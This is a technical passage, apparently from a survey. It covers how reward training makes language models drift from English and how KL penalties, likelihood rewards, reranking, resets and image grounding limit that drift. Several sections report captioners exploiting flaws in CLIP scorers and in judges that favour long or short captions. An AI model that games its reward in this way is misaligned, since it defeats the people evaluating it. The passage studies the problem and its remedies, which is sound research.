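A KL penalty instead compares the speaker with a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the speaker from before the reward training. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, give the standard form as

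$$R(x,m)=r(x,m)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(m\mid x)}{\pi_0(m\mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the speaker in training and $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy. Both probabilities depend on the input $x$. A message therefore costs the speaker reward if it has become more probable for this particular input than it used to be. Averaged over the speaker's messages, the cost is $\beta$ times the KL divergence $D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$.

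Sullivan and Koller define drift using this divergence in the opposite direction. The penalty grows when the model writes things that the frozen copy would not, so a model that settles on one ordinary solution to each problem receives only a modest penalty, although its drift is infinite by their measure.

The strictest approach is to freeze the generator altogether. Lazaridou and colleagues had a frozen captioning model propose 20 captions for the target picture, and trained a separate network, the reranker, to choose one of them:

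$$s_1,\dots,s_{20}\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x),\qquad \Pr(m=s_i)=\frac{e^{f_\phi(s_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f_\phi(s_j)}}$$

Here $p_0$ is the captioning model and $f_\phi$ is the reranker's score. The reward changes only $\phi$, the reranker's weights. Since the message must be one of the 20 proposals, the speaker cannot send a sentence more than 20 times as often as the captioning model would write it.

### Two words that trade meanings

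Suppose a speaker labels pictures, half of dogs and half of cats, with either "dog" or "cat". At first it writes the right word 95% of the time. During joint training, the speaker and its listener swap the two words, so the speaker now writes "cat" for 95% of the dogs. As in the two-button game, the pair succeed as often as before.

A likelihood reward cannot detect this swap. If the two words are equally common, each has a probability of 0.5 under a language model whose only input is the message. The average score is $\ln 0.5=-0.69$ both before and after the swap, so no value of $\beta$ would help.

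The KL penalty does detect it, because the frozen copy still expects "dog" for a dog. The divergence for each picture is

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 2.65$$

The swapped pair therefore earn $2.65\beta$ less than the original pair, which is enough to settle a tie in favour of English.

The penalty may not be enough if the listener has already changed. A speaker that maximises the penalised reward sends each message with a probability proportional to $\pi_0(m\mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. "Cat" becomes the more likely word for a dog once it earns about $2.94\beta$ more than "dog". With $\beta=0.1$, the weight that Lazaridou and colleagues used, that threshold is 0.29. In a game that pays 1 for success and −1 for failure, "cat" earns 2 more than "dog" if the listener has fully adopted the swapped meanings. The penalty can therefore stop a swap from beginning by chance,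 but it can't keep the speaker using the English meanings once the listener has stopped understanding them.

Reranking falls in between. Freezing the generator makes far-fetched substitutions rare, but the reranker can still select the generator's common mistakes. The captioning model proposes "cat" for a dog 5% of the time, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 proposals contains "cat". A reranker that always chose "cat" when it was available would call most dogs cats. But if the captioning model wrote "punk" for a dog once in 10,000 attempts, the reranker could send it at most 0.2% of the time.

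Real words are rarely as close in frequency as these. "Punk" is much rarer than "child" in photo captions, so even a likelihood reward would discourage an agent from swapping them. A prior that ignores the subject of a message can therefore catch semantic drift by accident, when the new word is unlikely.

### The translation game with a likelihood reward

Lee and colleagues tried language models trained on Wikipedia articles, on two collections of photo captions (MS COCO and Flickr30k), and on all three together. The scores for agents trained by reward are averages over three runs.

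| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None after the initial training on talks | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Agent B only, with Agent A frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both agents, task reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With likelihood reward, Wikipedia | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With likelihood reward, MS COCO captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| With likelihood reward, Flickr30k captions | 24.85 | 27.60 |
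| With likelihood reward, all three | 23.60 | 27.67 |

Training on the task reward alone lowered the English score by nearly 15 points, more than half its value, and raised the German score by 8.21 points. Keeping Agent A frozen while Agent B adapted to photo captions raised the German score by 6.07 points without any drift, so allowing Agent A to drift added only about two points.

The likelihood reward recovered most of the English and also raised the German score. This is consistent with Sullivan and Koller's third theorem, that loosening a limit on drift allows a higher reward, because the theorem is about the best possible model within each limit and these agents were well short of the best. A network of the same size trained to translate French directly into German scored 30.73. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraint gives the agents a smaller and more stable set of possible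 languages to search.

The caption models worked better than the Wikipedia model, probably because they encode what captions usually describe as well as how English sentences are built. Adding Wikipedia to the captions did not help, though the combined model's English BLEU differs from that of the caption models by only about as much as scores vary between runs.

A count by part of speech is more informative than BLEU, which doesn't show what kinds of drift the prior corrected. For each part of speech, Lee and colleagues measured how often the agent produced the words in the human English reference, using the TED talks rather than the captions.

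| Part of speech | Task reward alone | With likelihood reward |
|---|---|---|
| "To" | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Full stops | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Nouns | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Verbs | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Adjectives | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The likelihood reward restored function words but did almost nothing to restore content words, and adjectives became rarer. One reason may be that leaving out an optional word usually makes a sentence more probable, since each extra word multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below one.

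One example from the paper shows both effects. The human caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking on a table. The agent trained on the task reward alone began its message "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The agent with the likelihood reward wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks. The second message is much better English, and "man" has replaced "teaching". But it omits the colour black, as does Agent B's German, so in this respect the first message was more informative.

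The quotation marks are a side effect of the prior. They are common in the text on which researchers train language models but rare in the photo captions, and the agents used them far too often. The agents also drew on a smaller vocabulary. Across the development captions they used 2,438 different tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 3,197 for the agents trained on the task reward alone and 3,046 in the human captions. The single message with the highest likelihood is always a safe choice for earning a likelihood reward, which therefore favours stock phrases. A KL penalty has less of this effect because it can be rewritten as a likelihood reward plus a bonus for variety:

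$$-D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\pi_0(m\mid x)\right]+H(\pi_\theta)$$

Here $H(\pi_\theta)$ is the entropy of the speaker's messages, which is higher when they are more varied. Lee and colleagues added a separately weighted entropy bonus, but it evidently didn't keep the vocabulary at its original size.

The likelihood reward made changes of meaning less common but didn't eliminate them. Besides the agent that wrote "punk" for a child in 15 of 35 cases, Lee and colleagues saw similar swaps in other agents trained on the task reward alone and, less often, in agents also trained on the likelihood reward. They found none in agents whose reward included a check against the photograph. They don't give counts for any of these groups, so we can't tell how much the likelihood reward helped.

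### The picture game with a KL penalty

In the picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues measured fluency as $\log p(m)$, the log probability of a message under a language model that has no access to the picture. A value closer to zero means more ordinary English. They also had people act as listeners on the hard pairs. With 400 judgements for each speaker, a gap in listener accuracy of less than about 0.06 between two speakers could easily be chance.

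All the speakers below except the plain captioning model learned from the rewards of a joint listener.

| Speaker | $\log p(m)$ | Success with joint listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward | −8.63 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned, reward alone | −442.00 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned, with KL penalty | −11.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Multitask, caption weight 0.1 | −18.08 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
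| Multitask, caption weight 1 | −10.68 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Product of experts, caption weight 0 | −10.18 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Product of experts, caption weight 1 | −8.95 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Noisy channel | −10.02 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The KL penalty almost eliminated the syntactic drift. The speaker fine-tuned without it produced strings like "camping camping", and adding it brought $\log p(m)$ close to that of the captioning model. The penalty also raised human listeners' success from 0.62 to 0.69, but this was still well below the 0.78 they achieved with the captioning model, which had not been trained on the game's reward.

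Some of the remaining damage was semantic. For the camping picture, the speaker with the KL penalty wrote "mike is sitting on the tent". This is fluent English, but Lazaridou and colleagues mark "on" as wrong. The frozen reference had access to the picture, so the penalty could have discouraged this mistake, but the reference was an imperfect captioner and the penalty had a small weight.

Multitask training puts a similar pressure on the speaker by training it on the reward and on human captions at the same time, with a loss that is a weighted sum of the two. Raising the weight on the captions from 0.1 to 1 made the messages much more fluent, but people did no better with them. The joint listener succeeded 94% of the time at the lower weight and 90% at the higher, so it was getting information from the messages that people were not.

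A KL penalty in this game cannot detect that gap when the message is true, because the frozen captioning model receives only the target picture. The model gives "Mike has a hat" the same probability whether or not Mike also has a hat in the distractor, so the sentence gets the same penalty when it is useless as when it is helpful.

### How the rerankers work

Lazaridou and colleagues tried two kinds of reranker. Both represent each proposed caption by the words it contains, ignoring their order, and both learn from the joint listener's rewards.

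The product of experts combines the target and the distractor into a single list of numbers and scores each caption by how well it matches that list. It turns the scores into probabilities and multiplies them by the captioning model's own:

$$\pi(s\mid u,t)\propto p_\phi(s\mid u,t)\;p_0(s\mid u_t)^{\lambda}$$

where $u$ is the pair of pictures, $t$ says which is the target and $u_t$ is the target picture. The exponent $\lambda$ is the caption weight in the table. At zero, the captioning model still writes the 20 candidates, but its opinion of them no longer counts.

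The noisy-channel reranker scores the caption against each picture separately and converts the two scores into the probability that a listener would pick the target:

$$\pi(s\mid u,t)\propto p_\phi(t\mid s,u)\;p_0(s\mid u_t)$$

This follows from Bayes' rule and in effect gives the speaker its own small model of the listener. Suppose one candidate, "Mike has a hat", has a caption probability of 0.6 but fits both pictures, so the listener would pick the target half the time. Another, "Jenny has a ball", has a caption probability of 0.4, but the listener would pick the target 95% of the time. The products are 0.30 and 0.38, so the reranker ranks the second caption slightly higher, even though it is less typical as a description.

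People picked the target 86% of the time with the noisy-channel speaker. Lazaridou and colleagues found that it was the only speaker using generated captions that did significantly better than the plain captioning model. Its messages were also less probable than plain captions ($\log p(m)$ of −10.02 compared with −8.63), which makes sense because a detail that distinguishes one picture from another is usually less common than a detail that fits both. For example, the noisy-channel speaker wrote "jenny is wearing a funny hat" where one version of the captioning model wrote "jenny is wearing a hat". A strong prior can therefore work against the purpose of the training. Raising the caption weight in the product of experts made its messages more typical, and people's success rate went from 81% to 78%, though a gap that small may be chance.

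A low $\log p(m)$ can mean either that a message is broken or that it is unusually informative. A message that scores −442 is clearly broken, but scores between −8 and −12 are of very little use in distinguishing the two. Lazaridou and colleagues also tested whether $\log p(m)$ predicted which of a given speaker's messages people would understand, and it did so significantly for three of the nine speakers.

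The product of experts scored higher than the noisy channel with the joint listener (0.92 to 0.83) but lower with people. One explanation is that the product of experts can learn any association between a pair of pictures and a set of words, which leaves more room for a private code. It also used "tree" to mean the ground, although the captioning model that wrote its sentences never changed. This can happen because some of the 20 candidate sentences will be false, and a reranker that repeatedly picks the same false ones in effect gives their words a new meaning.

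However, the order reversed when the rerankers chose among human captions instead of generated ones. People succeeded 93% of the time with the product of experts and 88% with the noisy channel. Human captions are nearly always true, so either reranker had few false sentences to choose from. This suggests that the product of experts did worse with generated captions mainly because of the captioning model's errors rather than its own design.

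Reranking also depends on the frozen model proposing useful messages, because the reward has no influence on what that model proposes. If all 20 candidate messages are bad, choosing the best one does not help much. Lazaridou and colleagues warn that reranking would work badly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples might not fit the situation.

### Imitation and resets

With seeded iterated learning, Lu and colleagues tried to limit drift by interrupting the reward training. They start with a student agent that has learned from human text, copy it to make a teacher, and train the teacher on the game for a while. The teacher then writes messages for many inputs, and the student learns to imitate them for a limited number of steps. The next teacher is a copy of this student, and the cycle repeats. The idea is that the student can pick up regular patterns in a short period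 of imitation, while odd or inconsistent habits tend to disappear.

In one version of the translation game, seeded iterated learning raised German BLEU by 12.6 points and kept English BLEU at its original level. Ordinary reward training raised German BLEU by 11.3 points but lowered English BLEU by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning also improved the log likelihood of the English messages by 11%. But a separate model that had to find the right photograph from the English message did no better than before, so the messages became more fluent without conveying meaning any better. This is expected if imitation filters out irregularity, because a teacher that wrote "punk" for every child would be perfectly regular, and imitation would preserve the error.

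The procedure protected the English only while it was running. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway and continued with ordinary training, the English deteriorated sharply while the German kept improving.

Noukhovitch and colleagues later tried to reproduce the method with a newer type of network and a different training algorithm. Despite extensive tuning and correspondence with the original researchers, they got a lower score in both languages than with plain REINFORCE. Their own method, Elastic Reset, keeps a running average of the speaker's weights during training:

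$$\bar\theta\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,\theta+\eta\,\bar\theta$$

At fixed intervals, training resets the speaker's weights $\theta$ to this average $\bar\theta$ and resets the average to the original model. The speaker loses some of its recent drift but keeps much of what it has learned about the task. After 50,000 updates, the speaker scored 36.3 on English and 32.9 on German. Plain REINFORCE scored 29.6 and 33.2, and a frozen speaker scored 36.3 and 30.8.

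The timing may make the result look slightly better than it should, because the second reset came only about 4,000 updates before the final measurement. But Noukhovitch and colleagues also compared the methods throughout training, and Elastic Reset had the best English at every German score it reached.

In the same comparison, their KL penalty raised English BLEU only from 29.6 to 30.8. But the reference model for that penalty was a language model trained on English text alone, with no access to the French. The result is therefore about a prior on messages, not a penalty towards the original translator, though both can be reported as a "KL penalty".

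### The KL penalty in RLVR

In RLVR, the KL penalty has the form that can detect a change of meaning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes it as "commonly added" and writes it as

$$\tilde J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\left(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the full response, including the reasoning. The reference model therefore scores the reasoning as a response to this particular question.

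Many recent training recipes leave out the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe, drops it, arguing that it is unnecessary because a model learning to write long reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows *DAPO* in this. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while they reason, lists a KL coefficient of 0.0. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the penalty because it requires a second copy of the model in memory, and the two available GPUs could not hold both.

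The penalty's original purpose was to keep a model's text within the range where the reward is reliable. When developers train a model on human preferences, the reward comes from another network that has learned to predict those preferences, and that network is reliable only for text like the text it learned from. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that a program that checks a final answer has no such limits, so the penalty may only hold the model back.

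These are good reasons to think that a model can learn mathematics without the penalty, but not that its reasoning will stay readable, since an answer checker does not evaluate the wording. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) does warn that a model without the penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant output.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength for the KL penalty varies by subject, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none at all can give better results. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without the penalty in experiments where the reward came only at the end, with errors rising during training. But those models were trained from scratch and had no human language to preserve, so a KL penalty is not always a language-model prior. In these experiments, it kept learning stable by tying each model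 to a recent version of itself.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. With that coefficient, the penalty for swapping "dog" and "cat" would be less than 0.003, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, which would have happened about 25 times over 10,400 steps. The penalty limited how fast R1-Zero could drift but not how far, because each new reference model had already drifted. DeepSeek replaced the reference model to leave room for exploration over thousands of steps while keeping the training stable.

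R1-Zero was trained with a KL penalty, but its reasoning was still hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. A KL penalty therefore does not guarantee readable reasoning. R1-Zero is weaker evidence about what a stronger penalty towards a fixed reference would have achieved.

For R1, DeepSeek relied more on imitation. It collected reasoning from R1-Zero, kept examples with correct answers and a readable format, and had people and a language model rewrite them in a conversational style. It then trained a fresh copy of the base model on thousands of these examples before starting reinforcement learning again. This resembles seeded iterated learning, except that the teacher's messages were edited before the student learned from them. The editing also changed the pronouns in the reasoning. R1 tends to write "I", where R1-Zero more often wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. DeepSeek cautions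 that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that it reflects the company's design choices rather than human-like intelligence.

### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek also added a language-consistency reward to R1's training:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

The language-consistency reward adds the fraction of words in the reasoning that are in the right language directly to the rest of the reward. Reasoning entirely in the right language therefore earns 1, the same as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. This makes the language-consistency reward a far stronger pressure than the KL term.

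To measure how the language-consistency reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed about the same on the mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on the coding benchmark. The "slight degradation" that DeepSeek reports is therefore a small loss on one of two benchmarks, in a model much smaller than R1.

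The loss in accuracy may be larger in languages other than English. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that models trained with GRPO on questions in several languages tended to revert to reasoning in the dominant language of their original training data. *Think Natively* (2025) compared versions of a model trained with and without a consistency reward. The version without it was more accurate but answered every question in English.

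The consistency reward is also very narrow, because it prevents one visible symptom of drift and does not check grammar, reference or use. For an English question, a string of random English words would get full marks, as would "punk" used for a child or the repetitive passages in o3's reasoning. An ordinary language-model prior, however, might not catch a switch between languages. If a model answers a Korean question in fluent English, most language models would assign that text a high probability, so a likelihood reward could even encourage the switch.

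## What does perceptual grounding catch, and what does it miss?

A likelihood reward depends only on the English message, so a fluent sentence about the wrong subject can still score well. In the translation game, every sentence is a caption for a photograph, so Lee and colleagues rewarded Agent A for English that fits the photograph. They used the photograph only to score the message and did not show it to either agent.

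The score comes from an image-caption retrieval model, a network built to find the right picture in a collection from a written description. Like the listener in the picture game, it turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, with one half of the network for each. Training on photographs with human captions makes the lists for a matching pair more alike and the lists for a mismatched pair less alike. If $s(m,i)$ is the similarity between message $m$ and picture $i$, the usual way to get a probability is to compare the right picture with others:

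$$p_G(i\mid m)=\frac{e^{s(m,i)}}{\sum_{i'}e^{s(m,i')}}$$

This is high when the message matches picture $i$ better than it matches the rest. Lee and colleagues add its logarithm to Agent A's reward:

$$R=\log p_B(\text{De}\mid\overline{\text{En}})+\beta_G\log p_G(\text{Img}\mid\overline{\text{En}})$$

They write the added term as a log likelihood but base it on the ranking loss of their retrieval model, VSE++. Both favour messages that match their own photograph better than they match other photographs.

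This reward detects the swap of "dog" and "cat" that a likelihood reward misses. Suppose the comparison set has as many dogs as cats, and the right word's similarity is 3 higher than the wrong one's. Writing "cat" for a dog then lowers $\log p_G$ by 3. A speaker that goes from 95% right words to 95% wrong ones loses $2.7\beta_G$ on average, about the same as with the KL penalty. However, a speaker that used the synonym "hound" for every dog would incur a KL penalty, because the frozen copy rarely writes "hound", but should keep most of its grounding reward.

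### The translation game with photographs

Lee and colleagues tried the grounding reward alone and with each of their language models. The table gives averages over three runs, with the standard deviation of the English scores in brackets.

| Language model in the reward | English BLEU, no photographs | English BLEU, with photographs | German BLEU, no photographs | German BLEU, with photographs |
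|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.38 (0.67) | 14.20 (1.58) | 24.51 | 26.23 |
| Wikipedia | 21.63 (1.25) | 23.65 (1.91) | 26.88 | 27.87 |
| MS COCO captions | 25.05 (1.40) | 26.24 (0.28) | 27.66 | 27.86 |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.85 (1.14) | 25.99 (1.62) | 27.60 | 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 (1.05) | 24.75 (0.40) | 27.67 | 28.08 |

With grounding alone, Agent A's English scored 14.20, about half of the 27.18 it scored before reward training. This is probably because the retrieval model was trained only on well-formed captions. Even the wrong captions for a photograph were good English sentences about other photographs, so nothing taught the model to score broken English lower. A jumble containing "child", "sitting" and "rock" may match the photograph nearly as well as a sentence with those words does.

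When a language model was used to keep the output grammatical, the photographs helped most with content words. On the TED talks, the share of adjectives in the human English that the agent also produced rose from 0.21 to 0.33, which made up for the loss under the likelihood reward. Verbs rose from 0.18 to 0.26 and nouns from 0.39 to 0.43, while determiners hardly changed. The talks have no photographs, so the improvement must have carried over from captions to other text. The agent still missed two thirds of the adjectives, although the measure counts only exact matches, so synonyms count as misses.

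In the example of the old man in the black jacket, the agent with only a language model left out the colour, while the agent with both rewards wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table". The agent with both rewards was also less repetitive. About 84% of the tokens in its captions were distinct, compared with 78% for the agent with only a language model and 91% for people.

The agent with both rewards produced messages that were closer to the human captions than those of the agent without photographs, but slightly less probable under a language model. Measuring drift by fluency alone would therefore have wrongly ranked the agent without photographs higher.

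Swaps like "punk" for "child" were absent in the agents with both rewards, as expected, since a retrieval model trained on human captions is unlikely to match "punk" with a toddler eating a snack. But Lee and colleagues do not say whether swaps occurred in agents with the grounding reward alone, and the language model had already made them rarer, so the photographs may not fully explain their absence.

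### Are the pictures doing the work?

Training the language model on in-domain text improved the English more than adding photographs did. Replacing the Wikipedia language model with one trained on MS COCO captions, without photographs, raised English BLEU by 3.4 points to 25.05, whereas adding photographs to the Wikipedia model raised it by 2.0 points to 23.65. Developers who can get human text about the same kind of subject may gain more from it than from having a picture for each message.

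Some of the gain credited to photographs may also come from text. Lee and colleagues trained the retrieval model on Flickr30k, which supplied the photographs for Multi30k. The grounding reward therefore reflects how people caption these pictures, information that the language model trained on Wikipedia lacks. In the two rows whose language model was also trained on Flickr30k captions, the gain was only about 1.1 points, which is a fairer estimate of what the pictures add. Scoring each message against the wrong photograph would have been a useful control, but Lee and colleagues do not report it.

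The photographs probably improved the English slightly, but with three runs per condition, no single row is convincing alone. In each row, the rise in English BLEU is between 1.0 and 1.8 times its standard error, which is the typical error in a difference between two such three-run averages. But the English improved in all five rows, by an average of 1.5 points, and the standard error of that average is about 0.5 if the 30 runs were independent.

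Lee and colleagues also ran a bootstrapped Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two agents' messages sentence by sentence on resampled test sets. The agents with and without photographs differed at $p<0.02$ in every row. However, the test used only one run from each condition, the one with the median German score. It shows that those two trained agents differ, but it does not measure how much the result would vary if they were retrained.

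BLEU is also a poor measure of the errors that photographs should correct, because changing "black" to "white" in a caption alters only about one word in ten. The recovery of adjectives is therefore better evidence for grounding than the small rise in BLEU, since a language model trained on more captions would still tend to favour omitting adjectives.

### Using a picture to measure drift

A model that links pictures with text can also measure drift after training. Lazaridou and colleagues took a captioning model that they had trained beforehand and computed the probability it gives to a message when it receives the target picture:

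$$\log p(m\mid i)=\sum_t\log p(m_t\mid m_{<t},i)$$

They proposed this as a measure of semantic drift, alongside $\log p(m)$ for syntactic drift. They also counted the words, excluding common function words, and the three-word sequences that a message shares with the human captions of the target.

| Speaker | $\log p(m)$ | $\log p(m\mid i)$ | Shared words | Shared three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
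| Captioning model, no reward | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned, reward alone | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Multitask, caption weight 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Product of experts, caption weight 0 | −10.18 | −8.79 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

The measure $\log p(m\mid i)$ depends on grammar as well as meaning, because a captioning model gives a low probability to any ungrammatical message, whatever it is about. For example, the multitask speaker wrote "mike is jenny on the the tent" for the camping picture. Across the test set, its messages shared more words with the human captions than the plain captioning model's did, but its $\log p(m\mid i)$ was much worse.

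Subtracting one score from the other ought to remove the effect of grammar. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(m\mid i)-\log p(m)=\log\frac{p(i\mid m)}{p(i)}$$

which is how much more likely the target picture becomes once one has read the message. The difference is 0.91 for the captioning model, −1.59 for the multitask speaker and 1.39 for the product of experts. But for the speaker that repeats "camping", it is 162. With 10,000 equally likely pictures, even a message that identified one of them perfectly could score only $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2. The two models evidently disagree about how improbable gibberish is, so the subtraction makes sense only for messages that are still close to ordinary English.

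The product of experts does better than the captioning model on this difference, even though it sometimes used "tree" for the ground. An occasional change of meaning can easily be lost in an average. All of this speaker's sentences also came from a captioning model with access to the picture, and Lazaridou and colleagues acknowledge that such a speaker does well on $\log p(m\mid i)$ by construction.

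Counting shared words avoids the problem with grammar but doesn't capture who is doing what. If Jenny is wearing the hat and Mike is standing next to her, "mike is wearing a hat" could share every content word with the human captions. Counting three-word runs makes the score sensitive to word order, but then grammar affects it again, as the multitask speaker's 0.18 suggests. Both counts require human captions of the target, and both lower the score for a true detail that no caption mentions.

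Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether each measure predicted which of a speaker's messages would lead people to the right picture. Shared words were a significant predictor for six of the nine speakers, shared three-word runs for five, and the captioning model's $\log p(m\mid i)$ for none.

### Captioners trained on image-text scores

In the translation game, the grounding reward supplements a reward for the German. Work on image captioning shows what happens when a similar score is the whole reward. Much of this work uses CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with text from 400 million pairs collected from the web. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, trained a captioner to maximise

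$$\text{CLIP-S}(i,m)=2.5\,\max\left(\cos(f(i),g(m)),\,0\right)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's two halves and the cosine measures how closely their outputs align.

After the reward training, a version of CLIP ranked the right picture first for 42.5% of the captions, compared with 21.8% before the training and 29.5% for captions written by people. But the reward-trained captions' CIDEr score, which measures similarity to human captions and gives rarer words more weight, fell from 110.3 to 11.2. Cho and colleagues point out that some of this drop comes from true details that the human captions leave out. The rest is clearly syntactic drift, as in a caption that described planes outside a terminal in fog and then ended with "motion position area motionn".

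To fix this, they added a grammar score to the reward. They trained a small network on top of CLIP's text encoder to tell human captions from copies damaged by repeating, removing, inserting or shuffling words. With this score, CIDEr recovered to 71.0 and the right picture still came first 35.8% of the time. When people compared the new captions with the original captioner's, they preferred the new ones 49% of the time and the old ones 42%.

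Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, trained captioners with CLIP-S as the only reward, using three different image encoders. An automatic classifier accepted 24.7%, 3.9% and 2.6% of the captions as grammatical. When the reward came from a version of CLIP fine-tuned on cleaner captions, the classifier accepted about 72%.

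Their own method, DiCO, keeps the captioner close to a frozen copy of itself. The captioner writes five captions for each picture, and the scorer picks a winner $s_w$. Training then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{f_\theta(s_w\mid i)}{f_*(s_w\mid i)}-\beta\sum_k\gamma_k\log\frac{f_\theta(s_k\mid i)}{f_*(s_k\mid i)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $f_\theta$ is the captioner, $f_*$ is the frozen copy and the $s_k$ are the four losing captions. The weights $\gamma_k$ are larger for captions that score further below the winner. The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable, and the losers less probable, than they were under the frozen copy. Moratelli and colleagues derive it from a reward with a KL penalty. With the same CLIP-S scorer, about 95% of the captions were grammatical. Their CLIP-S was lower than that of the ungrammatical captions for two of the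 three encoders (0.837 compared with 0.865 for the largest), so for those captioners the highest scores lay outside ordinary English.

CLIP-S allows this because it takes little account of word order. In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) describe CLIP as matching objects with pictures while treating the caption much like an unordered bag of words. Training one of their captioners on CLIP-S raised the number of repeated words per caption from about 1.5 to 11.2. They then collected captions from such captioners and retrained CLIP to score them low, which brought repetitions down to 2.6. Negative examples made by hand, by repeating, removing or swapping words in human captions, worked much less well (a CIDEr of 41.2, compared with 81.4), which suggests that it is difficult to predict which flaws in a scorer a captioner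 will exploit.

A retrieval reward doesn't always ruin the language. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, rewarded a captioner when a frozen CLIP could pick the target from 100 pictures, using the softmax formula above and no language-model prior. On MS COCO, BLEU barely moved, from 32.60 to 32.31. One reason may be their very low learning rate, a tenth of the one Moratelli and colleagues used. The comparison with other pictures may also help, because if a meaningless phrase raises the similarity to every picture by the same amount, CLIP-S goes up but the softmax does not change. Dessì and colleagues found that their reward worked better than plain similarity.

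On Conceptual Captions, a collection of web pictures with text from the pages they came from, BLEU fell from 7.32 to 3.92, which would count as severe drift in the translation game. But the captions became more useful to people, who picked the right picture out of ten similar ones 47.6% of the time with the new captions, 36.2% with the old ones and 42.8% with the human captions. With 500 sets of pictures, the lead over the human captions could be chance, but the lead over the old captions is too large for that. The human captions were often vague (one was "digital art selected for the #"), so a fall in similarity to them is a problem only to the extent that they were good.

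The reward changed the captioner's vocabulary. The adjectives most typical of the human captions included "new", "other" and "musical", while those most typical of the retrained captioner were nearly all colours. Training also rewarded at least one false caption. It called a cartoon avatar a bird but mentioned its pink nose, which was enough for a person to find the right picture. Dessì and colleagues suggest alternating between several retrieval models during training so that the captioner can't adapt to the quirks of one.

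### Caption rewards in 2025 and 2026

The same problem with grammar appears in newer work. *L-CLIPScore* (2025) reports "language collapse" in captioners trained only on a lightweight version of the CLIP score, and attributes it to the lack of any constraint on syntax. Mixing the image-text score with CIDEr in a 7:3 ratio gave close to the best results on nearly all measures. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already used a remedy closer to that of Lee and colleagues, adding a text-only likelihood reward when training GPT-2 on CLIP similarity.

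Developers now have several ways to reward a caption for fitting its picture. *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) lists CLIP similarity, retrieval of the original picture, reconstruction of the picture from the caption, and success at a later task that uses the caption. *CapRL* (2025) uses the last of these. A language model that cannot see the picture answers questions about it from the caption, and its answers determine the reward. *CapRL* adopts this approach partly because vision-language models used as judges can favour captions for being long or short, and captioners learn to exploit that.

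A question-answering reward can give full marks to a caption that contains a lot of padding or false details that no question covers. *CapRL++* (2026), which extends the method to video, adds a length-based reward because longer captions often contained redundant text. *CCCaption* (2026) says that reinforcement learning has led to overly verbose captions and severe hallucinations, and it rewards completeness and correctness separately.

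A score for fitting the picture does not keep the text grammatical, so many of these systems add a check on language. *VCap* (2026) has a frozen model compare the caption with the picture and score the caption out of ten for correctness, completeness and text quality. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) trains with GRPO on several rewards for the content and length of a caption, and adds a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Lee and colleagues combined pictures with a language model in 2019 for the same reason.

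### Small errors, abstract subjects and true captions

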